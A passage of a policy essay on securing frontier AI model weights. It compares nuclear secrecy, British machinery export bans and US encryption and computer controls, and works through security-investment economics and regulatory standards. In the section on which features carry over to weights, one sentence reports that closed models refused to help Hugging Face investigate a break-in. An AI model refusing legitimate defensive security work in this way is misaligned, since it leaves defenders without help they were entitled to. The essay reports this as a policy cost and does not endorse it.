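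Secrecy alone did not keep other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies had helped, above all Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project. Most of the damage came before the 1946 act, under strict wartime secrecy. This shows that an insider can still defeat a rule that doesn't lag behind the technology. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. By then the harder part for a new nuclear state was getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes huge plants that other countries can often detect.

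### Machines and mechanics

Britain first tried to protect its technology by restricting skilled workers. A 1719 law forbade craftsmen to move to France or other rival countries and punished anyone who tried to entice them away. At first, the main concern was watchmakers and iron founders. There were few reliable manuals, so the best way to steal an invention was to bribe a skilled workman, according to an extract from *The Industrial Revolutionaries* published by Grove Atlantic.

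Cotton machinery then became worth protecting. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and in 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen. In the 1780s it added more tools and machines to the ban, including those of the metal trades. According to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, a captain who knowingly carried banned tools had to pay £100, and the officer who seized them kept half the proceeds of their sale.

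The designs still reached other countries, usually through people who understood them. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, an exile from near Manchester, spent decades collecting tools, samples and workmen for the French government. Samuel Slater trained in a mill that used Arkwright's methods, then sailed to the United States in 1789 without drawings. By the end of 1790, he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

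Whole machines were less useful on their own because buyers often had to hire British or Irish operators to run them, according to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history. Smugglers still shipped them. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on the main history of the bans, mentions heavy machinery leaving through major ports and insurance policies for the smugglers' losses. The reformer Joseph Hume told Parliament in 1825 that customs officers found it very difficult to tell banned machinery from the permitted kind, according to Hansard.

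The ban on emigration may have kept some skilled workers abroad. A parliamentary committee heard in 1824 that many British craftsmen abroad wanted to come home but stayed away because they wrongly believed they would be punished for having left. According to Hansard, the committee found the laws "both unjust and impolitic". Parliament repealed them that year but kept the ban on exporting many machines.

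For the next 19 years, a mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine that his former employer could not legally export. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, from 1826, records a complaint that a firm had to turn down orders worth £20,000 while skilled machine-makers emigrated to supply the same customers. The mathematician Charles Babbage, in a chapter from 1832 reposted as *On the Exportation of Machinery* (2023), said the ban sacrificed the people who made machines. The factory owners who used the machines wanted to keep them from foreign competitors. Officials increasingly granted licences for exceptions, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1843.

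Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of this effort. He concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. That does not establish how much time the bans gained. Arkwright's first water-powered mill opened in 1771. A copy was running in the German town of Ratingen by about 1784, and Slater's followed in 1790, so the technology took about 13 years to reach one competitor and 19 to reach the other. Some of that delay would have happened without any law, because foreign mills also needed capital, customers and trained workers, so the 13 and 19 years are best read as upper limits on the delay the bans caused in those two places.

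### Lags and directions

| Restriction | What put it under strain | Adjustment | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computers | American machine found at a Chinese military institute, 1997 | November 1997 | Under a year | Tighter |
| Fast computers | Clusters at 70,000 MTOPS, May 1999 | Threshold of 85,000, January 2001 | 20 months | Looser |
| Fast computers | 32-chip servers, which most makers did not expect to sell before 2003 | Threshold of 190,000, January 2002 | About a year early, or more | Looser |
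| 40-bit encryption | Students break a key, 1995 | 56 bits without key recovery, 1998 | 3 years | Looser |
| 56-bit encryption | EFF's machine, July 1998 | Any length, January 2000 | 18 months | Looser |
| Nuclear information | None needed | Secret on creation | None | Tight from the start |
| Nuclear information | Companies and allies shut out, 1946 | New act, 1954 | 8 years | Looser |
| British cotton machinery | Arkwright's frame, 1769 | First export ban, 1774 | 5 years | Tighter |
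| British skilled workers | Slater's mill, 1790 | Repeal, 1824 | 34 years | Looser |
| British machinery | Slater's mill, 1790 | Repeal, 1843 | 53 years | Looser |

In these four cases, officials tightened restrictions after a specific event frightened them or an influential industry, such as a computer ending up in a laboratory that wasn't supposed to have it. They loosened restrictions after years of complaints from companies that were losing sales, and by then the restricted item was usually available elsewhere. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and these are well known partly because the restrictions became controversial. Historians would pay less attention to a restriction that worked without controversy.

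The American lags are much shorter than the British ones. A president could change a computer threshold by announcement, while repealing the British bans took an act of Parliament. The computer industry also asked for increases regularly, and its request in August 2001 led to a new threshold within five months. No comparable lobby asked for stricter limits, which helps explain why the threshold rose faster than chip speeds.

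### Which features carry over to weights

Fixed technical thresholds go out of date for AI models as they did for computers, but in the opposite direction. A fixed MTOPS limit covered more computers every year, eventually including ordinary office equipment, so officials had to raise it. They would have to lower a fixed limit on training compute, because it misses more dangerous models as training methods improve. Pressure from affected companies, which had every reason to point out that the computer rule was out of date, led officials to keep updating it. That pressure would be missing for AI, since a developer whose model falls just below a compute threshold benefits from keeping quiet. The FRONTIER Act's threshold, which officials could only raise, therefore suits computers better than AI models.

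The computer rule covered individual machines, so buyers got round it by combining smaller ones into clusters. Similarly, a rule that covers only model weights leaves rivals free to distil a model through its public service or train an equivalent. In both cases, the ability the rule was meant to contain can spread even if the rule is perfectly enforced.

The 40-bit limit on encryption shows how restricting a tool can hurt defenders who need it. The limit left honest users with weak encryption, while determined opponents could obtain strong encryption. Limits on models that can hack carry some of the same risk. When Hugging Face tried to investigate its break-in, closed models refused to help. The comparison is imperfect because strong encryption rarely helps anyone attack a computer, whereas a model that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

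No known protection for model weights can be strengthened as easily as encryption. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles an attacker's work and takes the defender almost no extra effort. Halving a limit on outgoing data also doubles a thief's work, but it worsens service to customers.

The British experience is more relevant to know-how than to weights. Slater could carry the design of a mill in his head, and an AI engineer can do the same with a training method, but nobody can memorise two trillion numbers. Banning the movement of a weights file is therefore more realistic than banning the movement of engineers. Losing the file is also more dangerous than losing a spinning frame was. A frame could sit idle for years without mechanics, but whoever steals a model could have it running the same day without trained operators from the company that made it.

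Nuclear secrecy is the most attractive precedent for anyone worried that protection will come too late. A similar rule could require strong security for every new frontier model from the first day of training, and relax it only after tests showed that the model was harmless or that an equivalent was freely available. Nobody would then need to forecast when a model will cross a threshold. The rule would be easier to apply to weights than to ideas, because only a handful of companies train such models and they know when they start. It would also raise fewer free speech problems if it covered only the security of unpublished files. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges in the encryption cases disagreed about whether software is protected speech, generally according to whether they saw it as expressing ideas or performing a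 function. Weights look more functional than expressive, since no human can read them, but it is a guess that courts would agree.

A stolen bomb design was useless without uranium or plutonium, a second barrier that model weights mostly lack. Running a stolen model takes chips, and export controls make the best ones harder to get in China, but companies elsewhere can buy or rent enough to run a frontier model. Controls on AI therefore depend more on keeping weights secret than nuclear controls did on keeping bomb designs secret.

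Mistakes are also harder to undo with model weights than with computers. China returned the Sun computer in November 1997, and Russia agreed to move a group of IBM machines out of a nuclear weapons centre after two years of negotiation. Officials could find and count those computers. If a government returned a copy of stolen weights, inspectors could not tell whether it had kept another.

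## Why protection falls behind

Scholars have tried for a century to explain why rules lag years behind technology, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. If legislatures are slow, faster procedures would help. But if a company loses little when someone steals its model, faster procedures alone won't make it spend more on security.

### Slow rules and unwanted rules

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions change how people live before laws and customs adapt, a delay he called "cultural lag." One of his main examples was industrial accidents. Factory machines injured large numbers of American workers in the late nineteenth century, but most states adopted workers' compensation laws only in the 1910s. Until then, an injured worker usually had to sue the employer and prove negligence.

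David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in 1980. A society can easily control a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive. Open weights are an extreme case because controlling them after publication is close to impossible. Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily reverse, which is an argument for offering a model as a service for a while before publishing its weights.

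In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues popularised the term "pacing problem" for the law's failure to keep up with technology. They blamed legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower, and laws that assume technology will stand still. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a good example.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, objects that "lag" is often the wrong description. Most new technologies need no new law, because existing rules on theft, contracts or negligence cover them well enough. She divides the legal problems that new technologies do cause into four kinds, which are applied in the table to weights and to one earlier technology.

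| Problem | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule fits a new activity | No US law sets a level of protection for weights | A new law |
| Nobody is sure how a rule applies | Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export | A court ruling or an amendment |
| A rule covers too much or too little | The 10²⁶ threshold misses most Claude models of 2026 | A different threshold |
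| A rule has lost its purpose | The 40-bit limit on exported encryption | Repeal |

A gap in protection that is described as lag can also be the result of a decision. The US government, for example, had an export rule for weights in January 2025 and chose to drop it. Anthropic also chose to narrow its promise to protect against insiders eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

Bennett Moses's objection is convincing for protections that nobody has agreed to provide. For those, asking who would gain or lose from the protection is more useful than measuring how late it is. Lag is still a useful measure once a developer or government has committed to a protection, because a thief can exploit every month of delay.

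### What drove changes in patent law

Economists have long-run data on how governments adjust patent protection. Patents are only loosely comparable to controls on model weights, because an inventor publishes a patented invention and relies on courts to stop others from using it, whereas a developer keeps closed weights secret. But patent records help show whether governments respond mainly to technology or to economic interests.

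Lerner (2000), in *150 Years of Patent Protection*, compared the patent laws of the 60 countries with the largest economies in 1997, at seven dates from 1850 to 1999. He used guidebooks that patent lawyers had written for inventors, and left out countries at dates when they were not independent. He recorded which inventions each country protected, for how long, at what price and with what restrictions. He then tested how far wealth, political institutions and the origins of a country's commercial law explained the differences.

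All three factors mattered. With other factors at their average, having an elected legislature raised a country's chance of having a patent system from 88% to 98%, and the predicted patent length from 12 years to 15.5. Wealthier countries were more likely to have patents, but wealth had no clear effect on how long the patents lasted.

Legal tradition had the most persistent influence on patent law. Countries with German-style commercial law restricted patents on chemicals and medicines more than others did. Lerner suggests that these countries may have been behind in those industries when they first wrote their patent laws, but finds that this doesn't easily explain why the restrictions lasted. This is the study's best evidence of lag, because the restrictions seem to have outlasted the reason for them.

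Patent protection did not rise steadily as technology advanced. A movement against patents spread through Europe in the 1860s, and the Netherlands abolished its system. Many developing countries began with fairly strong patent laws and weakened them in the 1960s and 1970s.

Lerner (2002), in *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years*, examined 177 policy changes between 1852 and 1998 in the same group of countries. He found that 64% strengthened protection, 24% weakened it and 12% did some of both. International agreements had a strong influence. In the decade after the Paris Convention of 1883 and the years around the 1993 agreement on intellectual property, 90% of changes strengthened protection, compared with 57% at other times.

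Lerner also compared patent applications two years before and after each change, adjusting for worldwide trends. When a country strengthened its protection, foreigners filed about 5,000 more applications there on average. Its own residents filed fewer, both at home and in Britain, which he used as a stable point of comparison. Stronger laws therefore seem to have attracted foreign patent owners without encouraging more local invention, at least within two years.

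Patent applications often began to shift before a new law took effect. Lerner thinks this may be because governments discussed many of the changes for years, and some were then slow to implement them. He didn't measure these delays, so his data can't show how long patent law takes to respond to a new technology.

Chen and Puttitanun (2002) argue in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation in Developing Countries* that a government might prefer weak intellectual property protection because a country whose companies mostly copy foreign technology loses by banning the copying. As those companies get better at inventing, protection becomes more valuable to them. Chen and Puttitanun tested this on 64 developing countries from 1975 to 1995, using a 0-to-5 index of patent law and following each country over time.

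As income rose, protection first fell and then increased, with the turning point at about $2,010 per person in 1995 dollars. That figure matches the rounded coefficients that Chen and Puttitanun print, and the rounding alone could move the turning point anywhere from about $1,800 to $2,260.

Auriol, Biancini and Paillacar (2022), in *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Trade*, found a similar U-shape across 112 countries, using market size instead of income. Chen and Puttitanun found that stronger protection increased domestic patenting in developing countries, whereas Auriol and colleagues found that it reduced innovation there.

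On this evidence, economic interests and foreign pressure shaped patent law more than technology did. But neither Lerner nor Chen and Puttitanun measured technology directly. Chen and Puttitanun used income as a proxy for technological ability, but income is also associated with many other things, such as better courts. Lerner recorded the laws as written, which may differ from how courts enforced them.

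AI developers may be making a calculation like the one Chen and Puttitanun describe. A company that learns from its rivals' models has little reason to support strict controls until it has a model worth guarding. Alibaba and MiniMax fit this pattern, since both tightened access to some of their models as they became stronger competitors, but two companies are too few to confirm it.

### When other people bear the loss

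The theft of a dangerous model harms its developer, but much of the loss could fall on people who have no say in the developer's security budget. An inventor, by contrast, suffers directly from weak patent protection and so has a good reason to lobby for stronger protection.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a company should spend to protect a piece of information if it cares only about its own costs. Let t be the probability of an attack, v the probability that an attack succeeds against existing defences, and λ the company's loss if it does. Spending an extra amount z lowers the attack's chance of success from v to S(z, v). The company's expected net benefit is

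B(z) = [v − S(z, v)]tλ − z.

It should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar. The answer depends on how quickly spending improves security. In one of the two types of relationship that Gordon and Loeb studied, the simplest version is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1),

where α measures how effective the spending is. The best amount is then

z* = (√(αvtλ) − 1) / α.

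The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance (t) that someone will seriously try to steal a model's weights while they are valuable, and a 60% chance (v) that the attempt would succeed. The overall chance of theft is then 30%. If a theft would cost the developer $3 billion (λ), its expected loss is $900 million. Suppose also that the first $100 million of extra spending would halve the attacker's chance of success, which makes α equal to 0.01 per million dollars. Then αvtλ is 9, and its square root is 3. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α gives $200 million, the amount the developer should spend.

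A theft also harms others, for example through cyberattacks that use the stolen model. If that harm comes to $24 billion, the total loss is $27 billion, nine times the developer's own. Replacing λ with the total gives 81 under the square root, and the best amount rises to $800 million.

| Extra spending | Chance of theft | Expected cost to the developer, including spending | Expected cost to everyone, including spending |
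|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | $900 million | $8.1 billion |
| $200 million | 10% | $500 million | $2.9 billion |
| $800 million | 3.3% | $900 million | $1.7 billion |

A developer that spends $200 million has correctly calculated what is best for itself, but it leaves the chance of theft three times as high as it should be. Spending $800 million would save society another $1.2 billion. The developer is unlikely to spend that much voluntarily, because it would be no better off than if it had spent nothing.

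Gordon and Loeb showed that, for both types of relationship, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. For this developer, the ceiling would be $331 million, less than half the amount that would be best for everyone. The ceiling also depends on being able to buy security in small amounts. If only an $850 million building could stop the thieves, and it eliminated the whole $900 million expected loss, it would be worth buying even though it would cost 94% of that loss.

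In the other type of relationship, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1), spending achieves very little against an attacker who is almost certain to succeed. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, extra security is worth buying only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it extra spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. This may be part of why Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't try to stop states that target the company. If the loss in that example were nine times as large, extra security would be worth buying up to a 97% chance of success. Counting harm to others can therefore justify defending against attackers whom the company would otherwise ignore.

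Gordon and Loeb didn't intend their model for catastrophic losses or national assets. It assumes that a company treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a certain loss with the same expected value, but most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. So $800 million would be too low for the most dangerous weights, even if all the numbers in the example were right. The model also treats the threat as fixed, although a thief who finds one developer well defended may try another.

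### Competition and missing information

Competition makes the problem worse. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), argues that developers in a race may see security as a costly constraint and invest less in it if they think their rivals are doing the same. Former employees of frontier companies have said that their employers were lax about security because they didn't want to slow down.

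The delays can be large relative to a company's lead. Anthropic's reported six-week delay in training its next model equals 45% of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones in early December.

A developer also achieves less by acting alone. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and each has the 10% chance of theft from the earlier example. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41%. If one developer spends $800 million to cut its own chance to 3.3%, the overall chance falls only to 37%. If all five do so, it falls to 16%. A developer could therefore reasonably decline to pay for stronger security alone and still support a rule that made everyone pay. Anthropic's current policy similarly recommends SL4 to the whole industry without promising to reach it alone.

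Security measures can also slow research, a loss that doesn't appear in a security budget. If isolated networks and approval rules had made OpenAI's roughly $5 billion of research computing in 2024 5% less productive, the company would have lost $250 million worth of computing, more than the whole security budget in the example. Researchers notice such obstacles every day, but the benefit is hard to see because it consists of thefts that didn't happen. Slower research can't explain every weakness, though, because some measures, such as searching activity logs or planting fake weight files, hardly slow anyone down.

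Developers are also uncertain when a model becomes dangerous, and some doubt there is much danger. Anthropic could not determine how much its models would help someone carry out a biological attack. In 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist called fears that AI could threaten society "preposterously ridiculous".

Upgrading too late can do far more damage than upgrading too early, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait. It encourages delay mainly when the company pays for an early upgrade but other people are harmed by a late one. Better tests would therefore help less than expected if these incentives stayed the same.

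Governments have information about attackers that companies lack. Companies seem more likely to underestimate the threat than to overestimate it, because many state attacks never become public. If the developer in the example thought the chance of an attack was 12.5% when it was really 50%, it would spend only $50 million, and the true chance of theft would be 20% instead of 10%.

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry about how the government could help. They suggest that it could share intelligence and give developers access to its penetration testing and staff vetting programmes. This would be valuable, but a developer that counted only its own losses would still spend $200 million rather than $800 million, even if it were perfectly informed.

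The most convincing explanation for why developers set their security targets too low is that the harm from stolen weights falls partly on others, and competition strengthens this explanation. Long construction times better explain why a developer with high targets may still meet them late. Nobody has been able to test these explanations against each other, since AI companies don't publish their security budgets.

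### What has made organisations adopt standards

Other industries have had similar incentive problems. Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. In most of these sectors, the regulator or industry body had concluded that market forces would not produce adequate security.

The electricity industry shows how long voluntary standards can last. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry set up a body to promote reliability, but it had no power to enforce its standards and some companies didn't fully follow them. More blackouts followed, including the largest in the grid's history in 2003. In 2005, 40 years after the first blackout, Congress made it possible to penalise companies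 that broke the rules. The industry body had asked for the new powers because one careless company could bring down the whole grid.

The government acted sooner where a single failure could be catastrophic. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of the chemical sites covered by its anti-terrorism rules. A company needs a licence to operate a nuclear plant and must have safeguards, so it can't compete by leaving them out.

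| Sector | Reason to comply | What weakened the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Penalties since 2005 | Standards left out some recommended cybersecurity measures |
| High-risk chemical sites | Legal duty | Cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without an update; legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Health records | Legal duty | The number of investigators fell by 30% from 2010 to 2023 while data breaches rose |
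| Payment cards | Industry-wide certification | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure companies got certificates |
| Cloud services for government | Access to federal customers | Slow approvals led some agencies to use uncertified services |

Mitch and colleagues conclude that successful rules need a body with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards. If any of these is weak, more organisations fail to adopt the measures. California's SB 53 has penalties but no set requirements or compulsory audits. The FRONTIER Act would provide for all four elements, but the experience with health records suggests that its success would also depend on the new under secretary having enough staff every year.

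The government could also reward secure developers by buying AI services only from those that meet a security standard, as it already does with cloud providers. Mitch and colleagues rate this option as medium for security, because developers could avoid the requirements by giving up federal business. They rate compulsory standards as high for security but the most burdensome for industry. They rate industry-run certification below both for security, because strict requirements would discourage companies from joining.

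These ratings are informed judgements. Organisations publish so little about their security that Mitch and colleagues could not determine which of the existing systems works best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies, who would know most about what the rules would cost.

Common rules can still reduce developers' fear of falling behind rivals, provided each developer trusts that the others have to follow them too. American rules would not reassure a company whose closest competitor is in China, and strict ones could give that competitor an advantage. American rules would change incentives most among the US companies that now lead.

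The regulator would have to update its requirements much faster than in other industries. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a rate that would mean about 34-fold growth in two years. A detailed list of controls is easy to audit but quickly goes out of date. Congress could instead specify in law which attackers a developer must withstand, and let the regulator revise the list of controls whenever those attackers improve.
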